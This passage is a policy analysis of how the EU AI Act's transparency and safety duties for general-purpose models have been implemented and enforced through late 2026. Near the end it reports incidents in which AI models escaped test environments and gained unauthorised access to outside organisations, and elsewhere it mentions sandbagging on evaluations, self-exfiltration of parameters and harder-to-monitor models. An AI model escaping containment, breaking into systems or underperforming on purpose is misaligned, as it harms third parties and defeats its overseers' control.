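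No control group could settle the matter, because the duty covers every developer that offers general-purpose models in the EU. The counts could also have risen for reasons unrelated to developers' willingness to publish. Developers released many new models during the year, each of which can bring a new summary. The lab also got better at finding summaries, because it asks readers to send in any it has missed and press coverage has made more people aware of the project. Some of the summaries it first counted in August may already have been online for weeks or months.

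Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that, since August, the Commission has also contacted developers that hadn't published the training-data form or had ignored informal questions about copyright, according to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Mätzler, who represents some of these developers, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent all appeared on the lab's list after the change, so a letter from the Commission may have prompted them to comply after a year of legal duty had not.

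### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013, the Training Data Transparency Act, also took effect during this period, on 1 January 2026. As Orr explains, it requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data in twelve categories. These include the types of data, how the developer acquired and cleaned them, and whether they contain copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic material.

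xAI challenged the law in a federal court in California. In xAI v. Bonta, named after the state's attorney general, the company argues that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth Amendment, which protects private property. It also argues that the law compels it to speak, in violation of the First. The court ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company has appealed.

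California's law may have made the EU form easier to complete, though it can't explain why developers fill it in. A company that has already listed its data sources for California can reuse most of that work in Europe. Some of the facts in the EU summaries would therefore have become public without the Act.

The Californian disclosures seem to have the same weakness as the European ones. OpenAI's lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers, which is hardly more than the company wrote about GPT-5 in August 2025. According to Orr, the disclosure doesn't tell copyright holders whether their work is included. Both laws require a summary, and developers have responded mostly with generalities, which suggests that the vagueness comes more from their incentives than from the wording of either law.

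xAI's behaviour is an interesting test of this. While it was fighting California's law as a threat to its trade secrets, it published two summaries on the EU template, which asks for more detail in places, such as the names of crawled domains. The prospect of a fine may have persuaded the company. Or it may have found that it could fill in the European form without giving away anything it wanted to keep secret.

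### How smaller developers mention the Act

Most research on compliance concerns a few dozen well-known companies, but millions of models come from small firms, universities and hobbyists who share them on the platform Hugging Face. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) reports a search of the whole public site for references to the Act. The search covered everything users had created up to 2 September 2026, a month after fines became possible. This included about 4.2 million repository cards, the pages where owners describe a model, dataset or application.

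Two people read the 2,000 cards that matched the search terms and sorted them into categories, agreeing on about 95 per cent. They discarded the false matches, many of which came from "aia", an abbreviation for the Act that is also the language code for Arosi. That left 1,394 cards with a relevant mention, or 0.033 per cent of all the cards searched. Among model cards alone, about one in 2,000 had a relevant mention.

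Of these cards, 1,129 contain a statement about compliance or responsibility, often only a sentence or two long. Some owners declare that their model complies, while others pass the responsibility on, for example by stating that users in the EU "acknowledge that their use of this model is subject to" the Act. These statements are of little use to a buyer or an official because, as Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude, they focus on who is responsible for compliance and not on how anyone achieves it.

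Nine cards include a claim that the Act, or part of it, doesn't apply. The owner of one model argued that it wasn't general-purpose because its training took less than 10^23 operations, apparently unaware that this figure comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, not the Act.

Most cards on Hugging Face probably fall outside the Act's duties for general-purpose models, so the tiny percentage that mention the Act doesn't mean that almost everyone on the site is breaking the law. Over half of the cards belong to datasets and applications, not models, and most of the models are probably too small or too specialised to count as general-purpose. Someone who adapts another company's model also rarely becomes a provider. The search missed owners who meet a duty without naming the Act, write in another language, or put their documents in places it didn't cover. To measure compliance, researchers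 would have to identify the general-purpose models on the site and then look for their summaries.

Users of the platform put little pressure on owners. The researchers found only 15 discussions in which someone alleged a violation of the Act. One user started ten of them, and others reported that user for spam in three.

One discussion records that the owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image generators, announced they had deprecated both models, partly "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the Act. They also wanted to tidy up their range of models, so they might have retired these two anyway.

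## The Code's safety commitments and developers' practice

Besides disclosing summaries of their training data, providers of models with systemic risk have duties under Article 55 of the Act that govern their conduct. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate its systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

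*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) expands these points into the ten commitments of its safety and security chapter. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They also warned that hundreds of models might cross the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to keep the duties focused on the frontier.

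### What signatories promise

The chapter fixes some of the levels that a signatory must meet and leaves others to the signatory.

| Level | Who sets it | What the Code requires |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must assess | The Code | Four named risks |
| Point at which a risk becomes unacceptable | The developer | Measurable tiers, with reasons |
| Safety margin | The developer | One that is "appropriate" for the risk |
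| Time for testing | The developer | No minimum, but 20 business days suits most tests |
| Attackers that security must withstand | The Code, as a minimum | Insiders, and about ten professionals with up to €1 million |
| Delivery of the model report | The Code | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| First report of a serious incident | The Code | Within 2 to 15 days |
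| Publication | Mostly the developer | A summary, if the risks make one necessary |

Most of the fixed levels concern procedure and timing. How much danger is too much remains the developer's decision.

A signatory first writes a safety framework that describes when it will test a model during development, what level of risk it accepts and which safeguards it will add as the risk grows. The framework also names who is responsible for managing the risks and includes an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. The company must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy. At least once a year, the company reviews the framework and records any failure to follow it.

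Signatories must next identify the systemic risks their model poses. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Signatories must also look for others. The Code's examples include risks to privacy and public mental health, but each company judges which of these its model poses.

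The company then evaluates the model. Its testers must be at least as good at drawing out dangerous capabilities as the people who might misuse the model, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming in tests. The Code doesn't specify a test or pass mark. The company also estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, though it can use a word such as "moderate" rather than a number.

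The company compares the results with its own tiers. Suppose Quillon and a rival both measure cyber risk by how many of 100 practice break-ins a model completes. Quillon sets its tiers at 40 and 80, its rival sets them at 70 and 90, and both use a safety margin of 10. Each company's model completes 50. With the margin, Quillon's first tier starts at 30, so it must add safeguards before release. The rival's first tier starts at 60, so it can release its model as it is. Both companies have measurable tiers, including one that their model hasn't reached, as the Code requires. The AI Office could reject the rival's reasons for choosing 70, but the Code doesn't set a figure.

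If a company finds a risk unacceptable, it may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk and assessed the model again. This is the Code's strongest conduct rule, but its strictness depends on the risk tiers the company has chosen.

The Code's rules on safeguards are looser for safety than for security. Safety measures must withstand attempts to get round them, but the Code only gives examples, such as filtering training data or restricting access to vetted users. For security, an appendix lists specific measures, including encryption of the model's parameters and a review at least every six months of who can access them. A company that departs from the list must meet the same objectives another way. Models less capable than one that anyone can download are exempt from the security measures, presumably because a thief would gain little from them.

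Before release, the company explains in its model report why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that conclusion. The report includes all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each test, so officials can check the company's interpretation. For its most capable models, the company normally updates the report every six months.

Independent evaluators must test the model too, unless the company searched early and couldn't find qualified ones. After release, the company gives outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay their publications by more than 30 business days.

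Models that are no riskier than an earlier "safe reference model" are exempt from external evaluation and the public summary. Any model released before the Code appeared can serve as the reference if the company knows it well enough and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The exemption mostly helps with smaller models, since a new flagship is usually more capable than the last one.

The deadlines for reporting incidents run from the day the company learns that its model was involved. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Cybersecurity breaches include a model copying its own parameters out of secure storage. A final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident.

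The public may see little of signatories' frameworks and model reports. Signatories publish summaries of them only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and may remove sensitive commercial information.

### How much was already common practice

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Stelling et al., 2025) compares the third draft of the Code with the safety frameworks, model cards and other public documents of more than a dozen companies. It collects passages relevant to the measures under the draft's 16 safety commitments, and for most measures it finds passages from at least five companies. The paper doesn't assess compliance, and a relevant passage may promise much less than the measure it resembles. Still, the result suggests that the drafters mainly wrote down what some leading developers already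 claimed to do.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) supports this for the Code's final text. It compares twelve companies' policies and places passages from the Code beside them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023.

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on how people can use the model | 12 |
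| Oversight of how the company follows its policy | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of the model's parameters | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for stopping a release | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for stopping development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out the model's full capabilities | 7 |

The policies of the seven companies that had signed the safety chapter include 7.7 of the nine elements on average, against 7.0 for the other five companies. Meta refused to sign, but its policy has all nine. xAI's policy has six and Cohere's has four, though both companies signed. These counts don't suggest that signatories had much better policies than the other companies, but METR's table only records whether an element is present, so a vague promise counts as much as a strict one.

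Some parts of the chapter went beyond common practice. Of the twelve policies in METR's comparison, only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's covered manipulation. The Code's incident deadlines and confidential model reports were also new, and they mattered because they gave a regulator something to check. External testing was less common than one might expect from the policies. Wan and colleagues found that developers tested their flagship models extensively but often said little about their methods, and only some let outsiders test before release. The requirement to supply random samples could help officials here, but not the public.

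Overlap with existing practice reduces the Code's possible additional effect but doesn't eliminate it. When competition gets tougher, a company can drop a voluntary policy more easily than a commitment to a regulator. Anthropic used this argument in favour of a similar Californian law, which it said would ensure that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". The overlap exists partly because companies' own policies influenced the Code. Anthropic (2026) counts the Code among the rules that its policy and similar ones helped to inform.

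The Code could add the most at companies that had no safety framework, but several of them haven't signed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compared developers' frameworks with the Code measure by measure and found no public framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. The institute campaigns for stricter AI regulation and so has an interest in showing such gaps, but anyone can check whether a framework is online. Article 55 still applies to these companies if they offer models with systemic risk in the EU.

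### What changed after July 2025

If the Code affected developers, their safety frameworks should have moved toward its requirements. The dates come from the frameworks and from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

| Developer | Signed the safety chapter? | Dated versions |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | 2.0 (4 February 2025), 3.0 (22 September 2025), 3.1 (17 April 2026) |
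| Anthropic | Yes | 2.2 (14 May 2025), 3.0 (24 February 2026), 3.4 (8 July 2026) |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2 (15 April 2025) |
| xAI | Yes | 20 August 2025 |
| Meta | No | 1.1 (14 July 2025) |

Google's changes fit the Code best. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) says that version covered misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. Version 3.0 came out ten weeks after the Code and added a capability level for harmful manipulation, as Digital Watch's *Google DeepMind updates AI safety framework for advanced risks* reports. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that signatories must assess, and few companies had covered it.

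Version 3.1 raised the security standard for misuse risks. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new standard adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Those are the two groups that the Code requires every signatory's security goal to cover. If Google carries it out, the change affects the company's conduct as well as its documents, because better security takes money and engineers' time. Google also added a section on governance, another subject the Code requires, though the same analysis calls it thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

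The wording has also moved closer to the Act's. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) begins by referring to severe risks from "high-impact capabilities", the Act's term for the capabilities that qualify a model as one with systemic risk. However, when Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced version 3.0 for the company, they described it as building on "ongoing collaborations with experts". The case for the Code's influence therefore rests on the timing and the close match in content.

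Anthropic comes closer to naming the Code as a reason. In December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it described as its framework for California's law "and other regulatory requirements". Two months later it listed the EU's Code among the requirements that its public documents, including this framework, address. So the company wrote a new document partly for regulators, but it said that much of the content came from practices it had followed for years. When it announced that it would sign the Code, it likewise described the Code's principles as values it had long championed.

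Meanwhile, Anthropic loosened its voluntary policy. Under the old version, it promised specific safeguards once a model reached a specific level of capability. Version 3.0 separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduces a roadmap of public goals, which Anthropic explicitly distinguishes from "hard commitments". The company gave several reasons:

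- Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, for example, but that didn't prove that they were dangerous.
- It might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for more capable models without help from other companies or governments.
- Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.

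*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research organisation GovAI, says it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't keep. But it raises the concern that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The Code may have limited how far Anthropic could move away from capability tiers. Signatories must have these tiers for the four compulsory risks, and Anthropic's compliance framework includes them. In its voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the old AI Safety Levels are no longer central and appear in the table of contents only under an appendix. If the Code kept tiers in place that the company would otherwise have dropped, comparing its practice before and after signing would miss that effect.

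Version 3.0 also has features similar to the Code's. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, while the Code requires an updated model report at least every six months. Anthropic traces the idea for its reports to one on its safeguards from May 2025, before the Code was final. It introduced its strictest safeguards against chemical and biological misuse that month, and says its voluntary policy pushed it to develop them.

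There is less sign of change at OpenAI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still lists the April 2025 version of its framework, which predates the Code by three months. xAI published its framework a few weeks after signing the Code and based its thresholds on public benchmarks, which makes them easy to measure. But the Future of Life Institute found no specific process in it for identifying unknown risks. Meta rejected the Code, yet its framework comes closer to it on this point than xAI's does, because it includes a process that starts with workshops where experts look for new ways a model could cause a catastrophe.

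The next table shows how far the frameworks published in 2025 covered the four compulsory risks. The information on the compliance framework comes from Anthropic's announcement, and the rest comes from METR and from Bengio and colleagues.

| Developer | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
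| Anthropic (compliance framework) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Partly (advanced autonomy) | Not listed |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Partly (automated AI research) | Not listed |
| OpenAI | Chemical and biological | Yes | Partly (AI self-improvement) | Not listed |
| Meta | Chemical and biological | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

All the companies except Meta had signed the safety chapter, yet only Google listed all four risks. The others may have assessed manipulation in documents that only the AI Office receives, or they may not have fully complied with the Code during the year in which the Office was lenient. The public documents don't show which, so it is hard for outsiders to measure the Code's effect.

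### The Code or California?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) could also explain these changes. Since January 2026, large frontier developers have had to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply.

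New York's RAISE Act is similar but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Any changes developers have made so far because of the Act were made in anticipation of it.

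SB 53 better explains why developers publish complete frameworks than the Code does. The Code requires signatories to publish only a summary, and only in some cases, so a signatory could send the AI Office a full framework and publish nothing. But neither can explain why most large developers began publishing frameworks. Sixteen companies had promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and the twelve policies METR identified were all public before SB 53 took effect.

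The content of the frameworks is better evidence of the Code's influence. California's SB 53 is unlikely to be why Google added manipulation to its framework, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include manipulation and Google published version 3.0 a week before the governor signed the law. Google could have had its own reasons, but the Code is a more likely cause than SB 53. The cause of the later security standard is less clear. The standard closely matches the Code, but SB 53 was in force by then and also covers the security of a model's parameters.

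Other changes fit both laws equally well. In early 2026, Anthropic updated its policy on reporting breaches of its safety commitments, giving employees more channels and protecting them against retaliation. SB 53 protects whistleblowers and the Code encourages signatories to protect them, but Anthropic mentioned only that the new policy matched version 3.0 of its framework. A single document can also serve both laws. METR (2025) has written an example framework that marks which parts come from the Code and which from SB 53.

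Meta offers a possible comparison because SB 53 applies to it but the Code's commitments don't. If signatories improved their frameworks in ways that Meta didn't, the Code would be a plausible cause. Google, a signatory, added manipulation to its framework and Meta didn't, which fits this pattern. But OpenAI, also a signatory, hadn't added it in the version listed in February 2026. Mixed results from two companies can't show how the Code affects signatories in general.

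Comparing companies before and after July 2025 could also hide some of the Code's effect. The first draft of the Code appeared in November 2024, and Google and OpenAI both published version 2 of their safety frameworks during the drafting. If they adjusted these versions to the rules they expected, the baseline already includes some of the Code's influence.

### Frameworks and actual safety

In a February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues judged it "too early to assess in detail" how the EU and other new rules would affect risk management or actual harm, because the rules were so new. Bengio had chaired one of the groups that wrote the Code, so he had no obvious reason to understate its success. Outside assessments of whether developers followed their own frameworks were also limited, partly because most frameworks were recent, little information was public and no standard external audit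 existed. There was no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk was acceptable before it released a model.

Most of what has appeared since then concerns the frameworks themselves, including the new versions from Google and Anthropic. The Code's standard for judging them is the "state of the art", which it repeatedly requires and defines as going beyond best practice. But *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, April 2026) points out that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to decide which measures qualify.

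This gap affects how much the Code can add. If the state of the art means whatever the leading companies do, then those companies already comply, and the standard falls if they all become less careful. Eder and colleagues argue that developers' practice alone shouldn't define the state of the art. They propose that the AI Office, with help from its panel of scientists, determine which measures are technically feasible, worth the burden and open to independent checks. A published decision could require signatories to do more without anyone rewriting the Code.

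Evidence about practice is even thinner. The transparency index by Wan and colleagues covers some of it, such as whether companies describe their risk tests and let outsiders repeat them, but its 2025 scores are only a baseline. Between 2024 and 2025, Anthropic's score fell by 5 points, Google's by 6, OpenAI's by 14 and Meta's by 29. The stricter scoring applied to every company, so it doesn't easily explain Meta's much larger drop. If signatories are further ahead of Meta in a future edition, part of that gap will have opened before any of them could sign.

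## Enforcement since August 2026

Before August 2026, the AI Office largely had to take a developer's word for whether it followed its own safety framework. The Office can now demand documents, test models itself and open proceedings that can lead to a fine. By early December it had sent several developers formal questions but hadn't opened proceedings against any of them.

### From an alert to a fine

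| Step | What has to come first | What the Commission can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alert (Article 90) | The scientific panel suspects a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model meets the criteria for systemic risk | Investigate the model, or designate it as having systemic risk |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission needs the information to assess compliance | Demand documentation or answers by a deadline |
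| Evaluation (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate | Test the model, or appoint experts to do so |
| Required measures (Article 93) | For risk mitigation, an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" | Tell the developer to comply or to reduce the risk |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The Commission considers it necessary and appropriate | Limit the model's sale or take it off the market |
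| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach, and a chance for the developer to respond | Impose up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission doesn't have to take these steps in order. For example, it can ask questions without an alert, and it can fine a developer for a misleading reply without testing the model.

The panel described in the European Commission's *Article 90* has 60 independent experts, most of them academics, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. They include Bengio and Samwald, who helped write the Code's safety chapter and now advise the officials who enforce the rules. A simple majority must approve an alert, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel can also ask the Commission to send questions to a developer, which requires the support of only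 a third of the panel's members.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and anything else it needs to assess compliance. In the request, it must set a deadline and state the fines for a misleading answer. Euractiv reports that if a developer doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the developer for ignoring it.

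Before an evaluation, *Article 92* of the AI Act requires the AI Office to consult the AI Board. The Commission can then request access to the model, including its source code. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this access can include the model's parameters, the servers it runs on, and "all levels of access granted to employees". The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. Otherwise, the developer could study the tests and prepare its next model for them.

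Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may tell a developer to take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but not Article 55, which contains the safety duties. To require a developer to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission first has to evaluate the model and find serious cause for concern. It can fine the developer for breaching Article 55, or restrict the model, without taking these steps first, so the milder remedy takes more preparation than the harsher ones.

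In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, and the developer must appear at first sight to have broken the Act.

### The developer's rights

A developer usually gets a chance to talk to the AI Office before the Commission acts. The office may hold a "structured dialogue" before it asks for information, access or measures. In a dialogue about measures, the developer of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce that risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. It can reopen proceedings to impose a fine if the developer breaks a commitment or turns out to have supplied misleading information.

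Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. It can see the documents cited in the findings, with trade secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file unredacted if they keep it confidential. The Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Where the Act grants no specific right, developers have the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product surveillance, according to a recital reproduced by Springlex.

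The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. A developer therefore can't expect the risk of a fine for conduct in 2026 to pass quickly.

When the Commission consulted on a draft of the procedure, the technology industry association CCIA Europe (2026) called for stronger rights of defence and better protection of the models themselves. The second concern is serious because everyone with access to a model's parameters is another person a thief could steal them from. The final regulation requires outside experts to maintain security protocols, and the Commission can dismiss those who don't. The Commission also checks experts' business ties with developers over at least the previous 12 months. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations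 and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers it governs took effect.

### Who can complain

Outsiders can now report problems to the AI Office through two complaint channels and a third channel for anonymous whistleblowers (PPC Land, *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*).

The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build on a model report a breach of Articles 53 to 55. Quillon's recruitment customer could complain there if it never got usable information about Q1. If the Commission opened proceedings because of the complaint, it would have to hear the customer before dropping them.

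Everyone else can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but only for finished AI systems that the AI Office supervises. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, these are mainly systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. For example, a user could report one of these systems if it is a chatbot that doesn't identify itself as AI.

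The tool expressly excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55. A newspaper publisher that believes a training-data summary is false therefore can't use the tool, and it can use the other channel only if it builds products on the model. The publisher can write to the AI Office informally or sue for copyright infringement. Still, the Commission designed the summary mainly for rightsholders, so it is strange that they have no formal way to report a bad one.

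The whistleblower tool may matter more than either complaint channel because, although customers can see when a document is vague, usually only employees know when one is untrue.

### Staff and technical capacity

In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, gave the figures in reply to a member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU could enforce its rules on advanced models.

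The chairs of the Code's safety chapter expected 5 to 15 companies to have the extra safety duties. The safety unit would then have roughly three to eight people per company, enough to read model reports closely but not to rerun a large developer's tests on every new model. The Office can get help from the scientific panel, outside evaluators and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Mätzler reports that the Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

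The Office is still working out how to use its widest power. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to a January workshop on "embedded evaluation", in which independent evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access like an employee's. It asks who would be qualified, what they should be able to see, and when a company could delay or redact their findings. It lists internal-only models, monitoring systems and incident records among the material they might see.

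### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on Monday 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. The date is consistent with a Euractiv interview published that Wednesday, in which Virkkunen said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time "this week".

Virkkunen didn't name the recipients, but confirmed they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The Commission wanted to know how they protect their models and physical infrastructure to prevent people or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separate questions concerned copyright.

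Not every developer received a request. Virkkunen explained that the Commission had already been in very close contact with some of them. Developers therefore have a reason to cooperate early, since informal talks can spare them formal questions. The AI Office plans to continue such talks and may intensify them, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

The requests followed two incidents that became public over the summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

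On 9 October, Virkkunen met the scientific panel at a special session on loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that improves itself. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), she told the panel that the first requests had covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Five days later, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies.

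The AI Office then asked the two companies more specific questions, some of which came from the panel. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* summarises them. The companies had to report every instance in which a model breached containment, say whether each one affected the EU, and explain what they had changed in their risk assessment, safety and security as a result. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission wanted information on reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

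In the most recent news, from 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

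The Commission can already ask questions, demand access and evaluate models without opening proceedings. Proceedings are the formal route to a fine, so by opening them the Commission would mainly be telling the companies that it is considering one.

### Does the Act cover testing?

Both incidents happened during tests, and the Act largely exempts research and testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, excludes models still in research or prototyping. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

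Several lawyers have concluded that the incidents lie outside the Act. According to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026), however, Virkkunen considers the existing rules perfectly adequate for rogue agents.

Whether the two exclusions apply depends largely on whether the escaped models were already on the market, because both exclusions end at that point. Suppose Quillon runs new tests on Q1 a year after releasing it, and Q1 breaks into another company's servers. Article 55 has applied to Q1 since its release, so it would be a poor defence that Q1 was being tested at the time. Quillon would have a much stronger case for the exclusions if the model were Q2, an unreleased successor.

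The Commission could argue that Q2 falls under the exception for real-world testing because the attack hit a real company, but this argument looks weak. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. Quillon never meant Q2 to leave the laboratory, and breaking into servers wasn't its purpose.

Bloomberg's sources suggested another approach, treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The developer would then have breached the Act by misjudging the danger, and the break-in would be evidence of that. This argument works best if the developer already sells a similar model. Quillon has to assess whether people could lose control of Q1. If it badly underestimated Q2's ability to get out of a test environment, it may have made the same mistake about Q1. But Q1 and Q2 are different models, and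 a court might want proof that the assessment of Q1 was wrong too.

A third possibility is that the Commission relies on its guidelines, under which some models used only inside a company count as being on the market. If Quillon's service to customers already depended on Q2 during testing, the Commission could argue that the research phase was over, though Quillon could challenge that reading in court.

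The outcome will strongly affect developers' incentives. If the lawyers are right, a developer has the fewest duties under the Act while its newest and least understood model is unreleased, and it can extend that period by delaying release. If the Commission is right, an accident during a test can lead to a fine, which might make developers more careful about containment but also more reluctant to run risky tests.

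The courts may never decide whether the Act covers testing, because the companies could offer commitments on containment and the Commission could make them binding. Those commitments would still change how the companies test.

### What voluntary disclosure was worth

Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents before it sent its requests. Euronews reported that the Office judged these documents insufficient. The Commission has confirmed the requests but hasn't publicly explained what the documents lacked, so Euronews is the only source for that judgment.

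If the report is right, it is fairly strong evidence against relying on goodwill. OpenAI and Anthropic had about as much reason to be forthcoming as a developer ever will, because both had signed the whole Code, the incidents were already public, and both companies knew that the Office could soon compel them to answer. Yet a company that volunteers documents chooses which ones to send, and it may not know what officials need. A formal request removes that choice and changes the compliance condition, because an omission that carried no penalty in a voluntary document can now lead to a fine.

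The report also shows that someone at the Office, which has power over the developer, read the documents closely enough to find them inadequate. The argument that disclosure changes conduct depends on having such a reader.

Less encouragingly, the closest scrutiny followed incidents that the companies themselves had made public. A developer watching this might conclude that it is safer to keep quiet about an escape nobody else has noticed. The Act counters this with a duty to report serious incidents and fines for misleading answers, but both work only if the developer thinks someone could find out, for example because a victim might trace the attack or an employee might use the whistleblower tool.

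It is too early to tell whether the requests changed how either company contains its models. Any company whose agents had just hacked third parties would tighten its tests, even without a request from the EU. Evidence of enforcement's additional effect would have to come from changes beyond those the companies had already decided to make, or from changes other developers made after receiving similar questions.

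### The Code as a yardstick

The AI Office seems to have drawn on the Code in deciding what to ask. In August it asked about external evaluators' access to models, which the Code covers. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models but doesn't mention giving outsiders access. The Office's questions about theft by insiders or by the model itself also resemble the Code's security measures. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 89*, the Office may monitor whether developers adhere to approved codes.

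The same standard seems to apply to companies that didn't sign the Code. Mätzler infers from the requests that the Office expects a developer either to have signed it or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". This fits the gap analysis the Commission had already suggested to non-signatories.

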